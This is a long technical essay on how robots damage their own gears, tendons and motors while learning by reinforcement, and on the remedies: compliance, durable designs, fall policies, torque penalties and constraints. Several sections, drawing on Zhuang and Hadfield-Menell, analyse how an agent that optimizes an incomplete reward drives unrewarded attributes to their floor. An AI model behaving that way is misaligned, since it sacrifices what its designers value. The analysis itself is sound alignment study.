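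Compliant control, or control with low stiffness, limits the force from the first moment of contact. A force threshold stops the arm when a sensor detects too much force, so it takes effect only after the arm has hit something. If the arm moves at 0.25 metres per second and takes a hundredth of a second to react, its target moves another 2.5 millimetres in that time. That adds 5 newtons on the stiff arm but only 0.5 on the soft one. The two protections work well together.

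Compliance makes an arm less precise, however, and a soft arm may not push hard enough for some tasks. The hardware itself can also be soft. The grippers in Levine and colleagues' experiment had fingers that gave way slightly, so they adapted to oddly shaped objects, but they held objects loosely and tended to drop them.

Motors can also limit force directly. D'Claw's servos have adjustable limits on position, speed, voltage and current. A current limit roughly caps the torque, so a blocked finger can't keep pushing harder. But it does not protect the gears from external blows, which were the problem with the soccer robots' knees.

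*Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* describes a policy trained in simulation that regulated grip force on a real hand without further training. The engineers had calibrated the relation between motor current and torque, which is unreliable in cheap geared servos. This kind of control could let a hand hold an object no more tightly than necessary, which would reduce the load on its tendons and gears.

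### Tasks that reset one another

When a walking robot falls, it can stand up by itself and go on practising. With a robot hand, the object being handled has to return to its starting position, so if the hand drops a block out of reach, practice stops until someone puts the block back.

Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Reset-Free Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Task Learning*, solved this by training several tasks together, so that the end of one attempt serves as the start of another. Suppose a hand has to learn to pick up an object from a tray in a particular orientation. It could practise three tasks:

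- If the object is near the edge of the tray, the hand practises pushing it to the centre.
- If the object is in the centre but points the wrong way, the hand practises turning it.
- If the object is in the centre and points the right way, the hand practises lifting it.

When a robot hand learns several tasks together, failures in one task give it varied practice for the others. A failed lift may leave the object near the edge, where the hand can practise pushing again. A clumsy push may leave the object in the centre at an odd angle, which is a good starting position for practising turning. Gupta and colleagues' physical robot hand learned manipulation tasks this way without human intervention.

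Dropping an object need not damage the hand, which gives reset-free manipulation an advantage over reset-free walking. The main drawback is the extra running time. D'Claw and D'Kitty together averaged one broken motor per 483 hours. If that rate is constant, the chance of losing a motor is about 5 per cent in a day of continuous training and 29 per cent in a week.

As with soccer, the hardest skills would still take too much practice to learn on hardware. OpenAI's block-turning policy needed about 3 years of simulated practice without random variations, and about 100 years with them. A real hand would not need the variations, so 3 years is the better estimate. At the same failure rate, that much practice would break about 54 motors. The Rubik's cube policy used about 13,000 years of simulated practice, which would break well over 200,000 motors.

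Unattended training also needs a way to detect failures. If a motor breaks during the night, the algorithm may spend hours learning to control a hand with one joint missing, and the data from those hours becomes misleading once someone repairs the hand. A regular test movement could reveal the problem. Andrychowicz and colleagues used such a movement to adjust their simulator. They recorded the joint angles for a few minutes while each finger bent fully inward, stretched fully outward and then moved back and forth. An engineer could have a hand repeat this test every few hours and stop training when a finger no longer follows its usual path.

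## Robots designed to survive their own training

OpenAI's engineers tripled the life of a wrist tendon by fitting a larger pulley, without changing the reward or the learning algorithm. Other groups have designed whole robots to withstand training. Leo, an early example, had foam pads and elastic couplings, but its gears still broke. Engineers built four newer robots to withstand specific hazards: constant repetition for one that plays video games, overheating and gear wear for the Open Ant, and falls for a pair of two-legged robots.

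### A joystick robot that ran for weeks

*Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) describes the Robotroller, a robot that plays Atari games with a real joystick. A camera films the screen, and the policy chooses one of 18 joystick actions 15 times a second. Three servos move the stick and press the button, turning less than 12 degrees from their resting positions. The robot can't fall and doesn't have to move itself around, so the main danger is wear from millions of small movements.

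Every moving part turns on ball bearings, which protect the 3D-printed plastic from friction. The joystick made this difficult because when one arm pushes the stick sideways, the other arm has to move with it. Javed and colleagues mounted both arms on bearings whose axes meet at the stick's pivot, so the other arm tilts freely.

The early versions still failed. Screws came loose, the servos' plastic gears wore out, and in one robot the plastic piece that connects a servo to its arm broke. The team added thread-locking glue and replaced both kinds of plastic part with metal ones. Then the joystick itself wore out, although people use the same model for long periods without trouble. The cause was the controller in each servo, which had the general form

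u = K_P·e + K_I·∫e dt + K_D·(de/dt)

where u is the motor command and e is the remaining distance to the target. A large K_P made the movements jerky, so the team lowered it and raised K_I. That created another problem, because the middle term keeps growing for as long as the servo is short of its target. If the stick jams one degree away, this term is twice as large after two seconds as after one. The current could rise so high that someone had to restart the servo by hand.

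A safety layer solved this by making the servo's present position its new target and switching off the torque for a millisecond whenever the current exceeds 1.2 amperes. The Robotroller then learned six games in 5.5-hour runs totaling about 145 hours, without human intervention. Javed and colleagues report weeks of continuous use without visible wear on the metal gears. The robot lasted this long with a reward that came only from the game and had no integrity term. However, even a bad policy could choose only from joystick actions that the engineers had prepared.

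Completing 145 hours without a failure is good evidence that the mean time between failures is at least two days, but not that it is much longer. If the failure rate is constant, a mean of 48 hours would give about a 5 per cent chance of such a run. Ahn and colleagues' robots, which broke a motor every 483 hours on average, would have had a 74 per cent chance. The weeks of continuous use are stronger evidence, although Javed and colleagues don't give a total in hours. Their record also starts after the last design change, whereas Ahn and colleagues counted failures during development.

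A durable body also helps learning. Javed and colleagues trained policies for six hours on one Robotroller and then tested them on a second one of the same design, with a different joystick. Performance dropped in all six games. In Pong, the paddle moved the right way but kept narrowly missing the ball. The policies for two games improved when the team continued training them on the second robot. Replacing a single worn servo is a smaller change than replacing the whole robot, but it might also reduce a policy's performance.

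### Stronger motors for the Open Ant

The Open Ant has to carry its own weight, so its motors are under load whenever it stands. Lupu and colleagues built two versions. The standard version has metal-geared motors, weighs 1.2 kilograms and costs about $2,200. The Lite version has plastic-geared motors, weighs 0.98 kilograms and costs about $500.

The stronger motors also make the robot heavier. In the two-legged stance that the designers used for their calculations, each knee of the standard version needs about 0.66 newton-metres, compared with 0.54 on the Lite. But the motor's nominal torque rises much more, from 0.28 to 0.82 newton-metres. Heat grows roughly with the square of the torque. Compared with running at their own nominal torque, the Lite's knee motors would therefore produce about 3.7 times as much heat in this stance, and the standard version's about two thirds as much. The real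 margin may differ, because the calculation uses a different variant of the knee motor from the one in the parts list.

The team tested the robot's thermal limits by loading it so heavily that its joints could not move while the motors kept pushing for an hour. One of the Lite's knee motors reached its limit of 72 °C and shut down after about 30 minutes. The standard version's motors, which have a limit of 80 °C, kept working with occasional spikes in temperature. Heat sinks reduced these spikes but made little difference on the Lite, probably because the plastic housing trapped the heat.

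This test was much harsher than walking. In five 80-minute trials with SARSA(λ), the algorithm that Leo had used, the standard version learned to walk at 2 to 4 centimetres per second within about an hour. With soft actor-critic, both versions learned to walk in every trial, so the Lite's weaker motors didn't prevent it from learning in a short training run. The argument for metal gears is based on longer use, and the team did find worn plastic gears during development.

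The table lists the failures that Lupu and colleagues describe.

| Part | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Feet | Repeated impacts wore holes in them | Flexible 3D-printed "socks" |
| Hip cover | Broke under the stress of walking | Stronger connection |
| Leg shell | Broke when someone overloaded it by hand | Internal ribs |
| Leg housing | Cracked as stress built up | Stronger connection |
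| Plastic-geared motor | Gears wore, and excess thread-locking glue got in | Metal gears on the standard version |
| Outer shell | Cracked | Tighter screws |
| Power plug | Lost contact briefly, probably because of vibration | Direct connection to the circuit board |
| Leg | Broke during training, with one screw missing | Repair within ten minutes |

Most of these are problems with the construction of a 3D-printed robot, and a different learning algorithm might only have delayed them. Thread-locking glue fixed the Robotroller's loose screws, but it caused trouble on this robot when too much of it reached a motor.

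The broken leg was the only mechanical failure that stopped a reported learning trial. People had to step in more often to untangle the robot from its cables. The trials add up to 20 hours if soft actor-critic ran five times on each version. One breakage is too few to estimate a failure rate, and the missing screw may explain the break. The paper places the break in a SARSA(λ) trial in one passage and in a soft actor-critic run in another.

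As the feet wore down, the robot also scraped fine dust off its fibreboard floor, which altered their grip and so changed the conditions for learning. Narrow joint limits can also prevent a robot from walking after it rolls over. The Open Ant needs 140 degrees of knee movement to keep walking on its back, but the team restricted its knees to a 20-degree range in the trials with soft actor-critic.

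### A humanoid that fell 38 times

*Berkeley Humanoid* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-legged robot designed to survive falls. The robot is 85 centimetres tall, weighs 16 kilograms and has no arms. The team trained its walking policy in simulation and recorded 38 falls while testing and debugging the hardware outdoors: 15 on unpaved roads, 14 on grass, 6 on stone brick and 3 on a running track. They report only two hardware failures, which they attribute to loose screws and glue. After most falls, the robot was ready to continue within 3 to 5 seconds.

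The robot's low gear ratio probably protected its gears. As on the OP3, a blow to the knee has to spin up the motor, whose inertia at the joint is

J = N²·J_rotor

where N is the gear ratio and J_rotor is the inertia of the motor's spinning part. The knee motor of the Berkeley Humanoid has a rotor inertia of 0.00015 kg·m² and a gear ratio of 9, so J is about 0.012. That is roughly a quarter of the value DeepMind used for the OP3, a robot less than a quarter as heavy. The landing that put 9 newton-metres on the OP3's gears in the earlier example would put only about 2.4 on the Berkeley Humanoid's, while its motor can produce 81. A heavier robot may land harder, and its gears also have to support its weight, but they have far more strength in reserve.

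Liao and colleagues made the gearboxes from steel and ran most of the cables through the hollow centres of the joints, where movement damages them less. They left out springs and dampers, even though these can absorb impacts, because they are hard to simulate and slow training.

The reward may also have protected the robot. It penalized joint torque and abrupt commands, and it included a term that kept contact forces below a threshold to protect the gearboxes and other hardware. No experiment separates the effect of these terms from that of the robot's body.

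Two failures in 38 falls is about one in 19, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from just under 1 per cent to 18 per cent. That is a good record for a robot that has already learned to walk. A robot still learning might fall 100 times an hour, the rate assumed earlier for the Minitaur. At one failure per 19 falls, it would need a repair about every 11 minutes. Grass is also softer than a laboratory floor. As with the Robotroller and the Open Ant, the only record comes from the robot's designers.

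### A protective cover for a taller robot

HybridLeg, a two-legged robot from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign (UIUC), is more than twice as tall. Electronics For You's *Robots That Walk Faster And Safer* gives its height as 1.84 metres and its weight as 29 kilograms, and describes long reinforcement learning experiments as its purpose. A fall releases the energy

E = m·g·h

where h is how far the robot's centre of mass drops. If h is half the robot's height, a fall releases about 67 joules on the Berkeley Humanoid and 262 on HybridLeg. The average force on landing is roughly E/d, where d is the distance over which the robot comes to a stop. For HybridLeg, stopping within 1 centimetre would mean an average force of about 26,000 newtons, and stopping within 10 would mean 2,600.

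A lantern-shaped cover encloses the HybridLeg robot, and extra styrofoam protects its computer. According to Robotic Gizmos' *HybridLeg with Lantern Cover*, the robot detects a fall with a motion sensor, a microphone and motor sensors, then stretches its legs out and quickly pulls them in. Once it is resting on the cover, it stands up again.

Ten of the robot's twelve motors are near the pelvis, and the other two are at the ankles. A motor of mass m at a distance r from the hip adds m·r² to the leg's inertia. In an invented example, a half-kilogram motor would add 0.32 kg·m² at 80 centimetres, but only 0.005 kg·m² at 10 centimetres. Light legs are easier to swing, and in Meijdam's fuller gear model they also reduce the knock when a motor reverses. *Design and Fabrication of a Bipedal Robot using Serial-Parallel Hybrid Leg Mechanism* (Gim, Kim and Yamane, 2018) describes an earlier version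 that used carbon-fibre tubes and bearings to make such legs more rigid. However, moving a motor from the ankle to the pelvis doesn't make the robot lighter, and it raises the centre of mass, which can make a fall more violent.

At a conference in January 2026, Hirashima, Campos Zamora and colleagues presented the version that gets up by itself, according to UIUC's *Publications* list. Electronics For You mentions hardware experiments with squatting, walking in place and basic forward walking. The article doesn't report how many times the robot fell or how many hours it spent learning, so it is evidence that long training was a design goal, but not that the robot achieved it.

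### Holding the robot up

Engineers can also protect a robot by changing its surroundings. *Design and Control of a Recovery System for Legged Robots* (2021) says this can be worthwhile even for a sturdy robot, because after a fall someone has to reset it, check it for damage and perhaps recalibrate its sensors. If a part has broken, testing can stop for days, weeks or even months.

A simple safety frame catches a falling robot but leaves it hanging until someone resets it. *Design and Control of a Recovery System for Legged Robots* (2021) presents a system that catches the robot and sets it up for the next attempt. It can also pull upward with a controlled force, much as a parent holds part of a child's weight. If it carries a share s of the robot's weight, the torque on a standing knee becomes

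τ = (1 − s)·(m·g/n)·L·sin θ

With s = 0.3, the torque drops by 30 per cent and the heat in the motor by about half. The support therefore reduces steady overload as well as damage from falls. It does little to reduce torque reversals, because the policy's commands cause them.

A robot that trains with partial support learns to walk while carrying less than its full weight. When the support is removed, its feet press harder on the floor and its knees bend further, so the gait it learned may fail. Reducing the support gradually would give the policy time to adjust. The support system's designers say it can also follow the robot with minimal effect on its movement, in which case it would serve only as protection against falls.

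The Berkeley Humanoid learned to hop on one leg, but this skill may be less secure than it looks. Liao and colleagues used a safety rope in these experiments and sometimes had to help the robot balance, though they say the rope was slack most of the time.

### Learning to fall

A robot that has to move freely can still reduce the damage from a fall by landing well. Shi, Lyu and Wang (2025), in *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explain that falls are especially dangerous for humanoids because they are heavy, with a high centre of mass and many joints. Engineers have worked on this problem for over twenty years. *The First Human-Size Humanoid that can Fall Over Safely and Stand-up Again* (2003) describes a robot that bent and stretched its legs to reduce the impact of a backward fall. Shock-absorbing parts kept the remaining force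 within a permissible range.

*Guardians as You Fall* (2023) reviews later methods for two-legged robots. Some put out a hand or a foot at the right moment, some steer the robot to fall in a safer direction, and some soften the joints. One method uses a learned policy to choose which part of the body touches the ground next, so that the largest impulse is as small as possible. An impulse is force added up over time, and the total needed to stop a robot is

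∫F dt = m·Δv

where Δv is the change in speed. Stopping a 16-kilogram robot that hits the ground at 3 metres per second takes 48 newton-seconds. If the robot lands on one point, that point receives all 48. If it lands first on its hands, then on its knees and finally on its side, each contact might receive 16.

The largest impulse is an incomplete measure of damage because it ignores how long each contact lasts. An impulse of 16 newton-seconds means an average force of 3,200 newtons if the contact lasts 5 milliseconds, but only 800 if it lasts 20. Peak contact force and peak acceleration, which *Learning Arm-Assisted Fall Damage Reduction and Recovery for Legged Mobile Manipulators* lists among the usual criteria, reflect this difference. But whether a gear breaks depends on the torque at its joint, and a blow to the torso may put little load on the knee.

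Shi and colleagues use deep reinforcement learning to find protective falls, whereas most earlier work relied on hand-designed control. *Robot Crash Course* (2025) trains a robot to fall softly and finish in an artist-designed pose, with experiments in simulation and on a real robot. The real-robot examples of final poses are qualitative, so they show that the robot can control how it ends up, but not how much the method reduced the force of impact. A simulator can supply exact impact forces, but these depend on its model of floor contact, which is a known weak point.

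*Robot Crash Course* also suggests that robots could eventually fall on purpose if the landing does little harm. The total damage would then depend on the number of falls as well as their severity, so halving the damage per fall would not reduce the total if the robot fell twice as often.

*AGILOped* (2025) describes a simpler response to falling, tested on a real humanoid. The team pushed the robot over from various directions to test its hardware. When the robot detected a fall, it quickly moved its arms to brace itself and greatly reduced the stiffness of its joints, while keeping enough damping to slow them down. It bounced gently off its elastic battery backpack, pulled in its legs and pushed itself up again.

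Lower stiffness stops the motors from resisting the impact, and softening the joints only during a fall avoids the loss of precision that permanently soft joints would cause. But a sudden blow still has to accelerate the motors through the gears, so a robot with a high gear ratio, such as the OP3, would benefit less.

Protective equipment has to work repeatedly during training. *Shock Mitigation and Fall Recovery for Humanoid Robot* points out that protective frames can't fold away and that airbags can't return to their original state. It proposes a folding umbrella that opens when a motion sensor predicts a fall. The umbrella takes up little space when closed, and the robot can use it again after getting up.

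Like a recovery controller, a falling policy could protect a robot that is still learning to walk by taking over when the robot tips. Landing softly is easier than staying upright, so the policy might work in states from which no controller could prevent a fall. The timing would be difficult, because a policy that takes over too late has no time to move the arms into place. Taking over too early would turn a stumble into a fall and stop the robot from practising how to catch itself.

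## What the cases share, and how far the reward was to blame

The table compares the main cases. The last column shows how well the evidence supports the likely source of the damage. Where nobody reported broken parts, the table uses falls as a proxy for damage.

| Robot | Part damaged | Likely source | Did the reward penalize it? | Main remedy | Evidence for the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
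| Leo | Hip gearboxes | Falls and footsteps, plus torque reversals | Falls, yes; reversals only through energy use | Elastic couplings; smoother commands in simulation | Moderate: a bench test of five gearboxes |
| David's neck | Tendons | Jerky exploration noise | Slightly | Smoother noise or a filter | Fairly strong: same task before and after, but one aborted run |
| Minitaur | None reported; many falls | Early exploration | Rolling and folded legs, in the first experiment | Tilt constraint, stand-up controller | Weak: fall counts only from simulation |
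| A1 with a recovery controller | None reported; 4 falls | Early exploration | Every step under the recovery controller | Recovery controller | Moderate: other methods fell sooner on the same robot |
| A1 that gets up by itself | Unexplained malfunctions | Probably falls | Indirectly, through lost reward | Padding and joint limits | Weak: no list of broken parts |
| Soccer robots (OP3) | Knee gears | Impacts from fast gaits and kicks | Not at first | Penalty on knee torque | Moderate: breakages became rare, but no counts |
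| A1 and Go2 carrying loads | Overheated motors | Gaits that heated the motors too much | Not the temperature | Temperature term in the reward | Fairly strong: direct comparisons on real robots |
| Shadow Hand | Wrist joint and tendons | High load on the wrist | No | Larger pulley, better tensioners, lower torque limits | Weak: task, policy and design all possible |
| Allegro Hand | Motor cables at risk of burning | Fast, abrupt finger movements | Yes, weakly | Stronger filter | Weak: only the team's explanation |
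| D'Claw and D'Kitty | 29 motors | Long use and repeated collisions | Partly | Replaceable motors | Weak on the source, good on the failure rate |
| Open Ant | Feet, one leg, plastic gears | Repeated impacts, weak construction | No | Flexible "socks", stronger parts | Moderate: visible wear, few failures |
| Robotroller | Plastic gears, joystick | Constant small movements, jerky servo control | No | Metal parts, retuned servos, current limit | Fairly strong: 145 hours without human intervention afterwards |

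The main remedy was a new reward term only for the soccer robots and the overheating robot dogs. Javed and colleagues stopped the Robotroller's breakages without one, even though they printed its custom parts from cheap plastic on a consumer 3D printer. But a remedy is weak evidence about a cause. A larger pulley, for example, helps protect a tendon whether the load comes from the task or from a wasteful policy. Comparisons that change one thing at a time are more informative, and their results differ. Changing the exploration noise was enough on David's neck, while the reward made the difference for the overheating robot dogs.

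### The argument against the reward

The case for blaming the reward has three premises:

1. Wear affects neither the reward nor any constraint on the policy.
2. Some of the actions that cause wear also raise the return.
3. The learning algorithm favours whatever raises the return.

It follows that the algorithm will favour some actions that cause wear, even if a gentler policy would do almost as well.

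The assumption that wear has no effect holds best in simulation. The soccer robots' simulated knees had no gear teeth to break, so a hard landing had no later consequences. On a physical robot, a worn part usually lowers the reward eventually, and Leo's reward also penalized falls directly.

Whether harmful actions raise the return varies from case to case. In the simulations of Leo, the exploration rule OU produced a higher return than OU-PADA but a gait that was much harder on the gears. But the Shadow Hand seemed to do at least as well with its wrist joint locked, so the reward probably did not encourage moving it.

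The third premise does not hold at the start of training, before the algorithm has learned which actions earn reward. Meijdam names three causes of stress on a learning robot: the task itself, the harmful states the robot visits before it learns to avoid them, and random motions. Leaving out the reward makes sense in a thesis about the first minutes of learning, but the list would be a poor one for a policy that has finished training.

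### A theorem about incomplete rewards

When engineers leave a robot's condition out of the reward, it is rarely from indifference. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that designers often misspecify rewards unintentionally and unavoidably. They compare such a reward to an incomplete contract, which cannot cover every situation. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, list three reasons why rewards are incomplete: mistakes by the designer, things of value that are hard to measure, and the engineering effort a fuller reward would take. Robots provide examples of all three. DeepMind's team learned that the knees were vulnerable when they broke, cheap servos can't measure torque, and someone has to tune a weight for every term added to the reward.

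Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove what happens when a robot optimizes an incomplete reward for long enough. In their model, the state of the world is a list of L attributes, and the human's utility U rises with each one. A physical limit, C(s) ≤ 0, prevents all of them from being high at once, because C also rises with each attribute. Each attribute has a minimum value. The reward depends on fewer than L attributes, and the robot keeps changing the state until the reward is as high as possible.

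Their first theorem is that if the state settles down, every attribute missing from the reward ends up at its floor. If a missing attribute were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly and use the room this freed under the physical limit to raise an attribute that the reward includes. The reward would rise, so the state could not have been final.

Take an invented robot with two attributes, speed v and gear condition g, and let

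v + g ≤ 10 and U = 4·√v + g

The reward is v alone. The robot starts with v = 1 and g = 9, so the engineer's utility U is 13. As the robot speeds up, U rises to 14 at v = 4 and g = 6. An engineer would stop there, but the reward continues to rise. At v = 9, U is back to 13, and the robot ends at v = 10 with ruined gears and U = 12.6. Because the reward and U rise together at first, early progress is a poor guide to where training will end.

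The loss in this example is small because g can't fall far before it reaches its floor. If a ruined gear damaged other parts, so that g could fall to −20, the robot would reach v = 30 and a utility of only 1.9. A second theorem gives the condition under which the loss has no limit. Roughly, a large enough change in any direction must be either physically impossible or bad for the human, and the floor of some missing attribute must be low enough.

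### Which assumptions robots meet

The first assumption, that the reward omits something the engineer values, holds in nearly every case in the table. Even rewards with integrity terms usually omit some kind of damage.

The assumption of a strict trade-off holds less often. In the model, better gears always leave less room for speed, which is reasonable when a gentler gait is slower. However, a robot with a broken gear cannot walk fast, so beyond some point worse gears reduce speed. A physical robot that reached the end of the example would stop moving. A simulator that does not model wear removes this feedback, so the model fits policies trained in simulation better than those trained on hardware. This is consistent with the table, where both cases remedied mainly by a new reward term involve policies trained in simulation.

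The theorem also assumes that the robot optimizes its reward completely. Leo's gearboxes lasted five minutes, which was far too short for that much training. Even after full training in simulation, the greedy rule's gait was worse than OU-PADA's in both return and gear life, so the greedy rule had not sacrificed gear life for a higher return.

Losses are also limited for most of these robots. When a gear breaks, the engineer replaces it, and the loss is the price of the part plus the repair time. The theorem about floors still applies, but in practice it means only that a reward that omits gear life may lead to a policy that wears out gears at whatever rate earns the most reward.

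Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regular changes to the reward can avoid the problem. The engineer should reward the attributes that currently matter most, measured by

(∂U/∂s_i) / (∂C/∂s_i)

which is the gain in utility per unit of room that the attribute takes up. In the example this is 2/√v for speed and 1 for gear condition. Speed matters more until v reaches 4, and at that point the engineer should stop rewarding speed alone. The soccer team did something similar when it added a torque penalty after the knees broke. But the method requires the engineer to see the current state and react before it changes much, and gear wear is hard to see. Meijdam had to interrupt his bench tests to inspect the gears by hand.

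The guarantee also assumes an "efficient" robot, one that reduces a missing attribute only when doing so increases the reward. Random exploration violates this assumption because it can wear out gears without making the robot faster. If the robot may waste resources without limit, the safest choice in the model is to switch it off immediately.

### Putting a price on gears and falls

The nine exploration rules that Koryakovskiy and colleagues tested in simulation show how much the best choice depends on what an engineer counts. Suppose the engineer scores each rule by

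score = return − c·J − f·falls

where J is the predicted number of worn-out gears during training, c is the price of one gear, and f is the price of one fall. The prices below are invented for illustration. The scores use the average results for each rule.

| Rule | c = 0, f = 0 | c = 20, f = 0 | c = 20, f = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1,908 | 534 | 336 |
| ε-greedy | 2,109 | 526 | 174 |
| PADA | 1,824 | 1,787 | 1,277 |
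| PADA-2 | 1,930 | 1,832 | 1,535 |
| OU | 3,501 | 2,336 | 744 |
| ε-PADA | 2,193 | 1,084 | 836 |
| ε-OU | 2,012 | 747 | 537 |
| OU-PADA | 2,811 | 2,752 | 1,509 |
| AC-OU | 1,951 | 956 | 722 |

When damage is priced at zero, OU wins easily. At a price of 20 per gear, OU-PADA comes first, as it does at any gear price between about 12.5 and 900. Above that, PADA wins because it wears out the fewest gears. But pricing only gears leaves out falls, and the robot fell more than 12,000 times under OU-PADA. When a price of 0.1 per fall is added to the 20 per gear, PADA-2 comes first.

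Its lead over OU-PADA is only 27 points, while the uncertainty in the returns alone is at least 150 for each rule. The order is clearer with larger penalties. With a penalty of 20 per gear, PADA-2 has the highest score for any penalty per fall between about 0.1 and 1.25.

Leo's history gives a very rough estimate to replace the invented penalty for a fall. The simulated Leo fell about 5,000 times in 5 hours, or once every 3.6 seconds. At that rate, a real gearbox that lasted five minutes would have gone through about 83 falls. If falls did all the damage, each would use up 1/83 of a gear, which is a penalty of 0.24 if the penalty for a whole gear is 20. With that penalty per fall, PADA-2 leads by more than 500 points. However, the fatigue model behind J predicted far too short a life for the gears on Meijdam's test bench. If J is 120 times too high here as well, ε-PADA has the best score,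 though its lead of about 90 points is again within the margin of error.

Koryakovskiy and colleagues also choose the rule to suit the robot's weak points. They consider OU or OU-PADA practical if the gears are hardened steel and crashes do little harm. In effect, steel gears lower c.

The example is also limited because it scores the policies after training, and none of the nine learned from a reward that included these penalties. The robot's reward may already have penalized falls, in which case f penalizes them again. The scores therefore show that an incomplete measure can favour a harmful choice, but not that adding the missing terms to Leo's reward would have prevented the damage to its gears.

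### Damage before the reward has any effect

Random exploration can damage a robot before the algorithm has optimized anything, so even a perfect reward would not have prevented the damage to David's tendons on the first day. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a widely cited list of research problems by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, treats safe exploration as a separate problem from badly chosen rewards.

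A penalty also has to do its work through experience. Leo's algorithm corrects an estimate by a fifth of the error each time. Suppose one command makes the robot fall immediately, at a cost of 125 points, but its estimate starts at +50. Another command has an estimate of 0. After one fall the first estimate drops to

50 + 0.2·(−125 − 50) = 15

so the algorithm chooses the same command again. Only after the second fall does the estimate drop below zero, to −13. A penalty of 1,250 would reduce this to one fall, but no penalty could reduce it to none. With three motors and seven voltage levels, Leo has 343 possible commands in every state. The algorithm doesn't have to test each one separately, because it shares what it learns between similar states, but the example shows why raising the penalty soon stops helping.

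Koryakovskiy describes several attempts to shorten this stage. Schuitema treated positive and negative rewards differently so that the algorithm would learn about dangerous states quickly. Koryakovskiy used a schedule of easier tasks, inspired by the way children often sit, crawl and balance before they walk. In simulation, robots that followed such a schedule fell significantly less often than robots that tried to walk immediately. He also cautions that faster learning is not enough to prevent damage, contrary to a common belief, because the experimenter still has to keep the robot safe during the shorter dangerous period.

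### Falls already cost reward

Many rewards discourage falls even without a term for them, because a fall often ends the episode and the robot can't earn any more reward in it. Gear wear has no such effect until the gear breaks. The lack of a reward term for hardware damage therefore explains worn gears better than it explains falls.

How much reward a robot loses by falling depends on how well it can already walk. Leo's discount factor was 0.9962 per step, so a steady reward of r per step is worth r/(1 − 0.9962), or about 263·r. If Leo earned 2 points per step by walking, it would lose 526 points of future reward by falling, plus the penalty of 125. If it could only stand still, it would lose 1 point per step, a discounted total of 263 points if the episode never ended. Falling would lose it only 125, so on these figures falling is better than standing still forever. A fall therefore reduces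 the robot's total reward least, and may even increase it, while the robot is still unskilled and falls most often.

The implicit penalty also leaves out repairs. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) analyses a similar gap between an AI agent and the person it works for. If the process ends, the agent has no further losses to consider, but the person may face more later. Similarly, an engineer may spend an afternoon repairing a leg that snapped in a fall, but the return doesn't include that time.

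### Why a penalty for breakage is not enough

The obvious correction would be to subtract a large number of points whenever a gear breaks. For Leo this would have had practically no effect, because of discounting. At 0.033 seconds per step, a discount factor of 0.9962 gives a horizon of

0.033 / (1 − 0.9962) ≈ 9 seconds

The horizon is a rough measure of how far ahead the algorithm looks. A fall one second away still has 89 per cent of its full weight. A breakage five minutes away is about 9,090 steps in the future, and its weight is

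0.9962^9,090 ≈ 10⁻¹⁵

Discounting would reduce a penalty of a billion points to about a millionth of a point. Leo's episodes also ended at each fall, so the return from an early attempt covered only a few seconds. It would not have included a penalty for a gear that broke fifty attempts later, whatever the discount factor.

Changing the discount factor to 0.99992 would give the distant breakage about half its full weight. The algorithm would then have to predict rewards over thousands of steps and work out which of many torque reversals had contributed to the breakage. It would have to learn this from examples, each of which would require breaking a gearbox.

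Another obstacle is that Leo's state consists of joint angles and speeds, so the algorithm cannot distinguish a new gear from a worn one. As with a robot hand's slackening tendon, it would learn an average, here a risk of breakage too high for a new gear and too low for a worn one.

### Charging for stress, observing wear and setting limits

An engineer can avoid the delay by penalizing an immediate predictor of damage, such as torque. The penalty on the soccer robots' knees worked this way. For Leo, an engineer could calculate the penalty from Meijdam's fatigue model. If a gear is worth 3,700 points and would survive 370 reversals at full torque, each such reversal should carry a penalty of 10 points. A reversal at a third of full torque should carry a penalty of only about 0.4, because the gear would survive 8,900 of them. The penalties add up to the gear's value over its life, but the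 robot receives each one at the moment of the reversal, so discounting hardly matters.

How well such a penalty works depends on the model behind it. If the gear really lasts 120 times longer, as it did on the test bench, the right penalty for a reversal at full torque is 0.08 points, not 10. Leo earned 600 points per metre, so a 10-point penalty would cancel the reward for 1.7 centimetres of walking, which might discourage the robot from catching itself when it stumbles. A term that penalizes only the average size of the torque has the opposite problem, because it would hardly have distinguished the harmful signal on Meijdam's bench from the gentle one.

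A policy that receives an estimate of the gear's wear can walk normally on a new gear and more gently on an old one. The estimate could be the accumulated fatigue, J, since nobody can look inside the gearbox during training. But unless wear reduces the reward or the number of permitted actions, the policy may only learn to keep earning reward with a worn gear. The extra input also slows learning, and the algorithm needs experience with gears at every stage of wear, which a simulator could provide if it modelled the wear correctly.

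*A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Health Aware Control Strategy* (2020) includes wear in the objective. In simulation, the algorithm learns to run a motor so that its modelled wear reaches a set limit at a chosen time. This can make more sense than minimising wear, because a part that outlasts the experiment by years has no extra value. But the chosen lifetime was only 9 seconds, or 900 steps, so the consequences of each command arrived quickly, whereas D'Claw's and D'Kitty's motors ran for hundreds of hours per failure. The simplified wear model also depends on shaft speed and would not register the knock of a torque reversal. *Prolonging Tool Life* (2025) also uses expected lifespan to guide learning, but the lifespan is that of the tools a robot handles, not of the robot's own parts.

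A robot can also detect damage after it has occurred. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots* (2019), one neural network diagnoses what has broken, and the walking policy receives a code for the damage along with the usual sensor readings. The experiments used a simulated four-legged Ant and a six-legged robot. This method helps a robot continue after a breakage but doesn't by itself prevent one.

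A constraint can work without any of this knowledge if it limits commands directly. Of these remedies, only a cap on how fast the torque may change protects a robot from the start, because it applies to every command, including the first random ones. Constraints on average cost, such as the Minitaur's tilt constraint, lack this advantage because the algorithm has to learn to satisfy them.

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, if a constraint keeps every attribute missing from the reward exactly as it was, any increase in a suitably chosen reward also increases utility. But a robot wears its gears whenever it moves, so this constraint would rule out walking. The invented robot with v = 1 and g = 9 could not speed up at all, because any gain in speed would worsen the condition of its gears. A workable constraint has to permit some wear, and the engineer must again decide how much.

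The engineer also has to constrain the right quantity. PADA's limit on command changes did not prevent falls, and the soccer robots' limited motor torque did not protect their knees from hard landings.
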